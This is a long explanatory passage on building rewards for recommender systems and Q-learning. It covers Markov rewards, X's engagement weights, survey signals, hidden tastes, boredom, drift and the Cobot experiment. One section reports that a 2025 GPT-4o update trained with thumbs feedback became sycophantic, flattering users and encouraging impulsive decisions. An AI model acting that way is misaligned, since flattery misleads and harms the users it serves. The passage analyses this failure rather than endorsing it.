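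Adding history to the state makes the number of states grow exponentially, as with Pinterest's window of past videos. Ten earlier screens with two options each give 1,024 possible histories, and the last three songs from a catalogue of 1,000 give a billion. A Q-learner would have to keep visiting all of them. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

Recording one fact can require far fewer states than recording the whole history. If the user wants news at least once in ten screens, the state needs only a yes or no for whether news has appeared, which at most doubles the number of states. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an early algorithm that works out automatically what the state must record. The designer only has to write the reward as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events.

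A listener can rarely explain how the songs she has heard affect what she wants next, so a recommender system would have to learn this from her reactions. *Non-Markovian reward modelling from trajectory labels via interpretable multiple instance learning* (Early, Bewley et al., 2022) takes this approach, with a reward model that learns from people's judgements of whole sequences. The model includes a hidden state that carries information from one step to the next, so it doesn't rely on the assumption, made in earlier reward models, that people judge each step separately.

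### Checking whether a reward exists

For a small, fully known environment, a computer can determine whether a task has a Markov reward. Abel and colleagues use the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

V = Σ ρ(s,a)R(s,a)

Here ρ(s,a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. These weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can be used to find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with a positive margin. If there are none, no reward expresses the task.

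The algorithm compares each policy in the acceptable set only with the rejected policies that differ from some policy in the set in a single state. This is enough because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, leads from any policy to an optimal one. If the acceptable policies all outperform these rejected ones, no such series can lead out of the acceptable set.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the task's description if the rewards can take any value. If the designer must choose rewards from a fixed list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

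The test has little direct use for a recommender because the system's designer would need to know how every user moves from state to state and list the acceptable policies. Even a problem with four states and three actions in each has 81 deterministic policies. The right reward can also depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues give a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

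"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" estimates how common inexpressible tasks are by applying its test to random sets of acceptable policies. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each setting used 200 sets. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. It was higher when acceptable policies only had to beat the others and didn't have to be equally good. The experiment shows that failures aren't limited to specially constructed examples. It doesn't measure how often people's preferences can't be written as a Markov reward, because those preferences aren't random sets of policies.

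In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested Q-learning on a four-by-three grid with an exit and a fire, where 35% of moves slipped sideways. They computed a reward for two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies never aim toward it and rely on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, Q-learning with this reward quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the exit and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues point out that neither reward is better, since they express different goals. The fast learning is unsurprising because the computed reward contained a lot of information about the answer. Still, the result illustrates that Q-learning has no special trouble with an unusual preference once someone has found a Markov reward for it.

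### Risk and several aims

In their study of preferences that involve risk or several aims, Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one, because learners in complicated environments rarely find the best policy.

Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. If the gamble is a single step, the designer can represent this preference by replacing the reward of 11 with 9, which lowers the average to 4.5. This doesn't work when the person cares about the total over a session.

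The two-screen equation shows why. If we replace music and news with a hit and a filler track and divide both sides by two, a session with one hit, averaged over the two orders, is worth exactly as much as a coin flip between two hits and none. No Markov reward can represent the preference of a listener who would rather be sure of one hit, in either position, than take the coin flip.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5, a range that includes the 0.75 in Pinterest's experiment. If two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of steps in the same order, their totals differ only by a constant and a change of scale. A designer therefore can't transform the total so that large gains count for less, which is how economists usually model dislike of risk. There are exceptions in environments where only some sequences are possible, but using them requires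 detailed knowledge of the environment. Adding the running total to the state also solves the problem, but, as usual, this requires more states.

They prove that when a task has several aims, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Pinterest's system must therefore use a weighted sum of reactions, unless its designers add to the state or change the method.

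A weighted sum can't represent some ordinary preferences. Suppose an evening of comedies scores 10 for fun and 0 for learning, an evening of documentaries scores 0 and 10, and a mixed evening scores 4 and 4. A viewer who judges an evening by its lower score prefers the mixed one. With positive weights w for fun and v for learning, the weighted sums are 10w, 10v and 4(w + v). The larger of 10w and 10v is at least 5(w + v), so one of the unmixed evenings always has a higher sum than the mixed one.

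Fixed limits cause similar problems. Suppose a service wants as many saved videos as possible while keeping average complaints within a limit. Feed X brings one save per session but puts complaints one above the limit, and feed Y brings no saves and leaves complaints one below it. The service prefers an even mix of X and Y to X alone, because only the mix meets the limit. Now suppose the service must use Y in half of all sessions and can choose either the mix or X for the other half. Choosing the mix brings an average of a quarter of a save per session, while choosing X brings half a save and just meets the limit, so the service now prefers X. This reversal breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same numbers to show that goals with limits can fall outside their axioms.

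Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a viewer might want to be able to return to her old recommendations at any time, even if she never does. A reward can express this wish in any one known environment, but in general no single reward can express it in all environments. To write the reward, the designer would have to work out in advance which states allow a return, and model-free learning is supposed to make that unnecessary.

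### Whether the hypothesis is false

An earlier version of Skalse and Abate's paper was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Bowling and colleagues don't simply call the hypothesis true or false. The papers' mathematical results are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about what counts as a goal. Anyone who thinks a reasonable goal must satisfy the five axioms can dismiss a strict limit on complaints as a badly stated goal. Keeping the hypothesis this way seems to have a serious drawback, because services and parents have good reasons for setting strict limits.

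Markov rewards also have the practical advantage of letting algorithms compute values step by step, as Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Abel and Ho also list more expressive ways of stating goals, including average reward, constraints and temporal logic, and note that several of these permit step-by-step computation too. For tasks with several aims, Skalse and Abate suggest a policy gradient method that directly improves any smooth function of the separate totals. It could handle the viewer who judges an evening by its lower score, if that rule were smoothed. Ordinary Q-learning needs a single reward for each step, so it would need a larger state or a different update.

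A preference that satisfies all five axioms has a Markov reward, but that reward is defined over the experiences the preference concerns, which may include things the learner doesn't observe. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the learner and sends it the reward. In recommendation, the listener observes more than the learner, so a reward that matches her experience perfectly may exist even though no function of the recorded behaviour reproduces it.

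## Turning clicks, ratings and surveys into a reward

Engineers who design a recommender must build its reward from reactions the service can record. They choose which reactions to count, how much each is worth, and what to assume when the user does nothing. Q-learning tries to maximize the resulting reward, so these choices help determine what the recommender suggests.

### From a reaction to a number

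Most services rely on implicit feedback because, as *BPR* (2012) notes, almost every information system already collects it.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its main feed. Like Pinterest's reward, a post's score is a weighted sum of predicted reactions, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, counts about sixty predictions, including the chances that the user will like, reply to, share or report the post, and the number of seconds they will spend on it.

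The table applies four of X's weights to invented predictions for two posts.

| | Weight | Holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a report | −234 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 10 | 30 |
| Sum | | 0.14 | 0.273 |

The argument gets the higher score, although the user is less likely to like it and more likely to report it. If replies had the same weight as likes, the photo would score higher, at 0.095 to the argument's 0.048. X's feed sorts posts by predicted reactions and doesn't use Q-learning, but a Q-learner with this sum as its reward and γ = 0 would also choose the argument.

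*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not counts of past reactions. Some people wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score at all.

A Q-learner could also take its reward from users' actual reactions. If the predictions are accurate, the average reward is the same, but individual rewards vary far more. About one in 2,000 views of the political post would lead to a report and a reward near −234. With a learning rate of 0.01, that one report would lower the estimate by more than 2, over eight times the post's correct value. Predicted reactions give a steadier reward, but any error in the predictions becomes an error in the reward.

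Some reactions are barely voluntary. After Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that rewarding tweets for signals such as a reader pausing over them amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". In the example, viewing time makes up more than two fifths of the political post's score.

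Engineers also keep revising the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists four increases in X's penalty for a predicted "not interested" between August and December 2026, from 43.2 to 55.72. Each revision would give a Q-learner a new reward and therefore new correct Q-values, even if nobody's taste had changed. Engineers can recalculate the reward for every old step only if the logs contain the individual reactions and not just the totals.

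### What silence is worth

Most recommendations get no deliberate reaction. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 31,536 post views by X users but had only 961 likes, reposts and replies to analyse. A user who does nothing may have disliked the post, enjoyed it without pressing anything, or never noticed it.

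The method in *BPR* assumes that a user prefers items she has interacted with to all others, so a film she opened by mistake counts as better than one she has never heard of. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering and Ranking* (2020) warns that recorded reactions may not be representative of items that have none, especially when the system records only likes.

A Q-learner doesn't update its estimate for an item it hasn't shown, so it needs a reward for when a user doesn't respond only if it has recommended the item. The choice of zero point affects long sessions more than short ones because Q-learning adds up rewards over a session, so setting that reward to zero isn't neutral.

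Suppose a music service can play a song that the listener will save just before she leaves, or start a run of 20 background tracks that she will neither save nor skip. With a reward of 1 for a save and 0 for silence, the Q-values are 1 and 0, so the service plays the song. If the engineers then decide that silence indicates mild approval and add 0.1 to every reward, the Q-values with γ = 0.95 become 1.1 for the song and about 1.28 for the background tracks. The service now plays the background tracks, even though the engineers changed neither the order of the rewards nor the gaps between them.

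### Why order is not enough

Star ratings mainly show order, even though they look more informative than clicks because the user chooses a number. Five stars are better than three, and three are better than one, but Q-learning also needs the size of those differences because it averages the rewards that follow an action.

Suppose item A always earns 3 stars, while item B earns 5 stars with a chance of 0.4 and 1 star otherwise. If γ is 0 and the stars serve directly as the reward, the Q-values are

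A: 3

B: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6

so the learner recommends A. If an engineer records five stars as 10 instead, every rating keeps its place in the order, but B's value rises to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 and the learner recommends B.

The choice changes when the top rating is worth 6, which makes the step from three stars to five one and a half times as large as the step from one star to three. The ratings don't show whether the viewer's enjoyment rises by more or less than that. A service could find out by asking whether she would take a certain three-star film over a 40% chance of a five-star one, the kind of choice that the axioms in the previous section cover.

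Adding rewards over time has the same effect. With almost no discounting, a five-star video followed by a one-star video is worth as much as two three-star videos, since both pairs total 6. If five stars are recorded as 10 instead, the totals are 11 and 6. Policy gradient methods also average and add rewards, so they have the same problem.

Some services have reduced the scale to two values, as Netflix did when it replaced its five stars with thumbs up and thumbs down (*Simple Surveys*, 2019). Two values have only one gap between them, so for a single recommendation the item with the larger share of thumbs up wins whatever numbers the engineers assign, as long as "up" gets the higher one. But somebody still has to decide where approval starts. B pleases 40% of people whether approval starts at three stars or four, while A pleases everyone at three and nobody at four.

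Methods that learn only to rank items can avoid the issue. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering and Ranking* describes training objectives that depend only on whether the system correctly predicted which of two items a user prefers, not on the ratings' absolute values. A beats B in 60% of independent comparisons under either coding. But such a method can't take into account that a few people may love B.

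### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Even a perfectly spaced scale of engagement would measure only what people do, which is sometimes not what they want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would probably be right if it had held salad.

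Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, who reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, who thinks ahead. The platform wants to benefit the reflective self but can observe only how long the user stays. Four quantities describe a session:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested |
| W | The value of what she could be doing instead, per item |
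| q | The chance, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested |
| p | The chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, who then moves straight on to the next one |

In the first part of the session the reflective self is interested. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Once she has had enough, she leaves at the first item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Until then she gets nothing from the items and loses W on each. These extra items number p/(1 − p) on average, so her expected net benefit S and session length T are

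S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app in the first place, and both S and T are 0.

The following cases use W = 1 and otherwise invented values:

| Content | v | q | p | Session length T | Net benefit S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds her interest longer | 1.6 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
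| Harder to stop watching | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Harder still | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| More items of lower value | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

In the second and third rows, the session grows from five items to eight, but the user gains more than before in one case and nothing in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart. The last row illustrates how longer sessions can mean less benefit even when the user has no impulsive self, a point Kleinberg and colleagues make in passing.

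If a Q-learner receives a reward of 1 for every item watched and has a discount factor close to 1, its Q-values will approach the expected session length. If the available feeds differ only in p, it will raise p from 0 to 0.75 but no further, because at 0.8 the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, sessions are longest exactly where the user's net benefit is zero, so the risk of losing the user limits the learner only at the point where the user no longer benefits.

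Engagement and benefit can also rise together at first, before benefit falls while engagement keeps rising. Suppose content that appeals more to the impulsive self is also more valuable to the reflective self, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the session grows from five items to six and the net benefit rises from 3 to 4. At p = 0.75, the session is eight items long and the benefit is back to 3. At about p = 0.87, the session exceeds 11 items and the benefit is 0. An engineer who tested only the increase from 0 to 0.5, and checked it against an honest survey, would correctly find that engagement is a good proxy reward, but this would stop being true as the learner kept increasing engagement.

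The model assumes that every item in a session comes from the same distribution, that the platform doesn't adapt while the user watches, and that the user can estimate in advance how much she will benefit from a visit. It also assumes that only the reflective self's preferences are real, which is a judgement about welfare that the model can't establish. Someone who considers an idle evening of videos a pleasure like any other would include some of the impulsive self's enjoyment in S.

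### What audits of Twitter and X found

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far engagement departs from what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and also obtained the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

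Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological list.

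The algorithm did at least as well as the chronological list on tweets in general, so these results don't show that engagement is worthless as a reward. The modest gap between engagement and stated preference appeared mainly in political content. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study covered a single moment.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by the answers to that question. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People seem to want some of their bias even on reflection, so a reward based on stated preferences would preserve it. With so few tweets to choose from, the researchers couldn't test whether people would welcome civil posts from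 the other side.

Epstein and colleagues studied 715 X users in September and October 2024, using a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. Users' stated values correlated positively with the values in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the algorithm amplified (−0.15). Epstein and colleagues looked for the cause of this difference by examining each type of reaction separately.

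Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values. Replies were much less closely related to people's values, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but the formula Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The example of the photo and the argument shows the same effect. Epstein and colleagues accept that they haven't established the cause, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. In a replication, the amplified values still conflicted with Democrats' own values but agreed slightly with Republicans'.

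Neither Twitter's ranker nor X's is a Q-learner, so both audits are evidence about the reward and not about the algorithm that maximises it.

### Survey answers as rewards

If behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, a service can ask them. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. However, engagement remains the dominant signal.

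*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" below some videos and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". The question appears only after the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The app asks it on about 0.5% of views, and viewers click on fewer than 2% of those requests, so a million views produce at most about 100 answers.

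There are so few survey answers that clicks and watch times would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own small set of adjustable numbers within the ranking network, and behavioural data can't overwrite these numbers. A further training objective moves the main ranking towards videos that people called satisfying. This objective uses only the order of the answers, so the engineers don't have to decide how much better "satisfied" is than "dissatisfied".

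In a seven-day test of the system on 5.1% of traffic, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the app and 0.5% in the other. "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports larger effects. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied, then reduce them to two values. They train a small model to predict these values from the main system's existing predictions, and its output raises or lowers a video's place in the ranking.

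When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raises this precision to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches are still wrong, and it misses about a third of the videos that viewers do find interesting. In an experiment with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

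Satisfaction and engagement rose together in both companies' experiments, as in the second row of the two-selves table. That is encouraging, but companies have little reason to publicise a survey-based change that reduced watch time. Both experiments also judged success partly by the survey used to train the system, and neither shows whether people were later glad they had spent the extra time.

A Q-learner needs a reward after every recommendation, even when the viewer doesn't answer a survey. Counting missing answers as 0 would favor videos whose viewers answer more often. Suppose 90% of answers about video A are positive but only 1% of its viewers answer, while video B gets 50% positive answers from 2% of its viewers. If a positive answer counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, the average reward is 0.009 for A and 0.010 for B, so the learner would rank B higher. Engineers can avoid this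 by training a reward model on the answers and using its predictions for every view, as Meta does in ranking, but most of the rewards are then guesses about what people would have answered.

Self-selection is harder to correct. Suppose Kuaishou's app sends out 5,000 questions and half the viewers are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 1% of the dissatisfied ones, the company gets 50 positive answers and 25 negative ones, and concludes that two thirds are satisfied. The usual correction, weighting by age or past activity, helps only if people who answer resemble people of the same age and activity who don't. It can't help when satisfaction itself makes people more likely to answer. Meta lists bias in who receives and answers its surveys among the problems it still has to solve.

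A viewer who has had a bad day may give a good video a low score. If mood varies at random, such errors average out over enough ratings, and Q-learning needs only the correct average. The errors don't average out if mood is correlated with the item. For example, if a service mostly recommends documentaries late at night, when people are tired, documentaries will get lower scores than they deserve.

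Survey designers must also choose what to ask. Kuaishou asks about satisfaction and Facebook about interests, while Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, propose asking Meta's users whether they intend to return. A viewer might be satisfied by a video outside her interests, or by one that gives her no reason to come back. None of the three questions covers W, the value of what she could have done instead, so she may be satisfied with each of ten videos and still wish she had gone to bed after the third.

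### Thumbs in the reward for GPT-4o

Developers of language models face the same choices when they use people's reactions to a model's answers. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

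OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rates a model's responses to a prompt using several reward signals, then trains the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. This is a policy gradient approach, not Q-learning. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

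A useful signal can tip the reward toward flattery, as these invented numbers show. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, the honest answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4. If thumbs ratings count double, the flattering answer wins by 2.2 to 2. The ratings could still be accurate for most answers, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong.

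OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and reacted favourably. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial measured success partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, so behaviour that the new reward had encouraged was likely to score well.

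The rollout started on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback because the user presses it to express approval. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, though, it may come from the impulsive self as easily as a click does. A user who has just been told her plan is brilliant can sincerely approve of the answer and learn only months later that the plan was bad.

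## Feedback that depends on the person, the history and the learner

Q-learning's convergence proof requires an action's average reward to depend only on the state and the action. But a listener's reaction to a song depends on who she is and what she has just heard, as well as the song itself. If she is deliberately training the system, her reaction may also depend on how well it has been doing. In principle the state could include all of this, but the system can't observe some of it, and recording the rest can make the state too large to learn from.

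### Tastes the system can't see

Suppose half of a service's listeners value jazz at 1 and metal at −1, the other half have the reverse tastes, and everyone values pop at 0.2. The system doesn't know which group a listener belongs to, so it has a single state for everybody. The average rewards are

jazz: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

metal: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0

pop: 0.2

so a Q-learner plays pop to everyone. It earns 0.2 per song, while a system that knew each listener's group would earn 1. More data won't close the gap. If every song goes to a new listener drawn at random, the theorem's conditions even hold, and pop really is the best choice for a system that can't tell the groups apart. A policy gradient method would choose it too.

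The conditions fail once a listener stays for several songs. The next jazz song will be worth 1 to her if she enjoyed the last one and −1 if she hated it. Her past reactions therefore help predict the next reward, but the state leaves them out, so it lacks the Markov property. The task is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a full state with the Markov property exists (here it includes the listener's group) but the learner observes only part of it.

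The usual remedy is to use the listener's history in place of the hidden part. In this example, one reaction to jazz or metal is enough to identify the group. Take γ = 0.75 and a session with no fixed end. Once the system knows the group, playing the listener's favourite songs has a value of 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4. Playing jazz to a new listener earns 0 on average but reveals her group, so its Q-value is 0.75 × 4 = 3. Playing pop earns 0.2 and reveals nothing, so its Q-value is 0.2 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.45, even if the system plays jazz next. The learner therefore starts with jazz, although half of new listeners hate it. With γ = 0 it would keep playing pop and never identify the group, because pop's immediate reward of 0.2 is higher than jazz's average of 0.

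Real reactions are noisier. Suppose jazz fans finish a jazz song 80% of the time and metal fans 20%. One finished song raises the probability that the listener is a jazz fan from 50% to 80%, a second raises it to 94%, and a skip cancels a finish. The number of finishes minus the number of skips therefore captures all the evidence in the history about which group the listener belongs to. This works because the two groups and their habits are known. With thousands of overlapping tastes, nobody knows which short summary would be enough, so engineers use a neural network to compute one.

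The history is also only as informative as the songs in it. Both groups like pop equally, so a listener's reactions to an evening of pop can't show which group they belong to. If the state holds only the last five reactions, then after five pop songs in a row it no longer contains any evidence from earlier songs. And if a service has always played pop, an off-policy learner can't learn from its logs who likes jazz.

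### Songs that wear out

A listener gets bored with repetition even when her group is known. Suppose song A is worth 0.2 if she has just heard it and 1 otherwise, while song B is always worth 0.5. The learner has one state, with γ = 0 and α = 0.5, and its estimates start at 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

| Play | Song | Reward | New estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
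| 3 | A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | A, as a random trial | 1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | A | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 7 | B | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The estimate for A depends on what the learner has been playing. Repeating A makes it look worse than B, and a random trial of A after a run of B makes it look better again, so the learner keeps switching between them. Shrinking the learning rate over time doesn't solve this, because the estimate for A then settles at about 0.5. The learner repeats A whenever the estimate is above 0.5 and avoids it whenever the estimate is below. It then earns about 0.5 per song, no more than if it had always played B.

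If the state includes the last song, the averages are fixed again. After A, the learner finds that B is worth 0.5 and A only 0.2. After B, it finds that A is worth 1 and B 0.5. So it alternates and earns an average of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 per song.

Part of the problem in the one-state version is specific to Q-learning. A policy gradient method with the same single state could learn to choose at random, as long as it credits each choice with later rewards as well as the immediate one. Playing A 31% of the time earns about 0.58 per song, since A is usually fresh when it plays. A Q-learner can't learn a mixture like this because it picks whichever song has the higher estimate. Without the extra state, both methods earn well below 0.75.

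Real boredom builds up and wears off gradually. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models it as a bandit, a task in which the learner chooses repeatedly from the same set of options. Each option, such as a song, has a satiation level. Playing the song adds 1 to the level, which then shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. The song's reward is a base value minus a multiple of the level. If the reward is 3 minus three times the level, and the level halves at each step, four plays in a row give rewards of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. After two steps of rest, the song's reward is back up to about 2.3.

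If all songs have the same base value and wear out and recover in the same way, the best policy is to play whichever is worth most at the moment, which means playing them in rotation. Otherwise, it can be better to hold back a favourite. An example from the paper, with numbers added, has three slots and two songs, X with a base value of 1.75 and Y with a base value of 1. Satiation levels halve at each step and the multiple is 1. X is worth at least as much as Y in every slot, and playing it three times earns 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Playing X, Y, X earns 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25, because X recovers while Y plays. A Q-learner with γ = 0 would not learn to hold X back, even if the state included both satiation levels, because it ignores the effect of one play on the next.

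The computing time for finding the best sequence grows quickly. Liu and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to find it for five options and 30 plays. Planning in blocks of 15 plays or fewer took under two seconds and earned a similar total.

When satiation also varies at random, the learner can't observe its current level, so it becomes another hidden state. Liu and colleagues show that two numbers can summarize each song's history: how much satiation had reduced its reward when it last played, and how many steps ago that was. This summary is much more compact than a list of all past plays, but it relies on the model being right and on the system observing the listener's enjoyment directly.

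The learner also has to discover how quickly the listener tires of each song, which their algorithm does by playing each one many times in a row before it starts to plan. In a run of 1,000 plays with five songs, this phase would take about 100 plays, or 20 in a row for each song, and few listeners would put up with that. They tested the algorithm only in simulation. The model also assumes that playing one song doesn't make the listener tire of the others, though they point out that someone sick of one pizzeria would probably avoid another. Some tastes grow with exposure instead, as brand loyalty does. A later section covers systems that change what people want.

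### Tastes that drift

A system can add boredom to the state because it has recorded the plays that cause it, but it has no record of a new job or a breakup. If such an event changes what a listener enjoys, the learner needs a constant learning rate to keep up. A higher rate adapts faster but makes the estimates noisier. In the table, each reaction is 0 or 1, and both are equally likely while the listener's taste is steady.

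| Learning rate | Plays needed to cover half of a change in taste | Typical error while taste is steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |

If she enjoys one song 50% of the time and another 60%, Q-learning can distinguish them with any reliability only at the slowest of these learning rates. But at that rate, if a song plays once a week, its estimated value takes more than a year to move halfway to the new value after her taste changes.

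No learning rate avoids the compromise. Suppose her average enjoyment moves randomly up or down by about 0.01 between plays. The learning rate with the smallest error is then about 0.02, and even then the estimate is typically off by 0.07, however long the learner continues. A service can collect reactions faster by pooling many listeners, but that brings back the averaging that led to pop for everyone.

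Liu and colleagues cite a general result on how changing rewards affect regret, the amount by which a learner's total reward falls short of the best policy's. If average rewards are fixed, a good bandit algorithm can limit regret over T plays to roughly √T. If the averages change over time, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, regret after a million plays is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The result holds for every learning method, so the difficulty with drift is not specific to Q-learning.

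### Cobot

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where users chat and act by typing commands. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report what happened from May to October 2000, when users could train the agent with rewards and punishments.

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood in the room, raise a topic in one of four ways, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a word game that users join if they agree with a phrase such as "tired of Lewinsky". Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted common gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker rewards and punishments.

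Cobot's designers expected users to disagree and to change their minds, so they gave it a separate policy for each user. It acted on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. Cobot could always identify who was in the room, so this accounted for differences in taste between users, and it kept the most active trainers from deciding everything. But Cobot had to learn each user's taste from that user's feedback alone, and most users gave little. In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random.

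Learning worked for the few users who kept giving feedback. User M gave feedback on 594 actions, and M's policy chose roll calls 99% of the time, compared with 22% for random choice. User S gave feedback on 69 actions, and S's policy chose comments on the mood 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. Both policies closely matched what each user had rewarded, and Cobot's behaviour shifted towards their wishes when they entered the room.

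Some policies also depended on recent events. Cobot's state included whether there had been a recent roll call and whether Cobot had already used the same phrase. The policy learned for one user, O, depended on these facts, apparently because O especially disliked repeated roll calls. Including recent events in the state is the same remedy as adding the last song to it.

However, Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, so the experiment failed by the standard measure of reinforcement learning. Isbell and colleagues explain that users valued novelty and grew tired of things they had liked at first, and that they saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wished. Both M and S gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned what they wanted. The researchers concluded that average reward may be the wrong measure of success when the rewards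 come from people.

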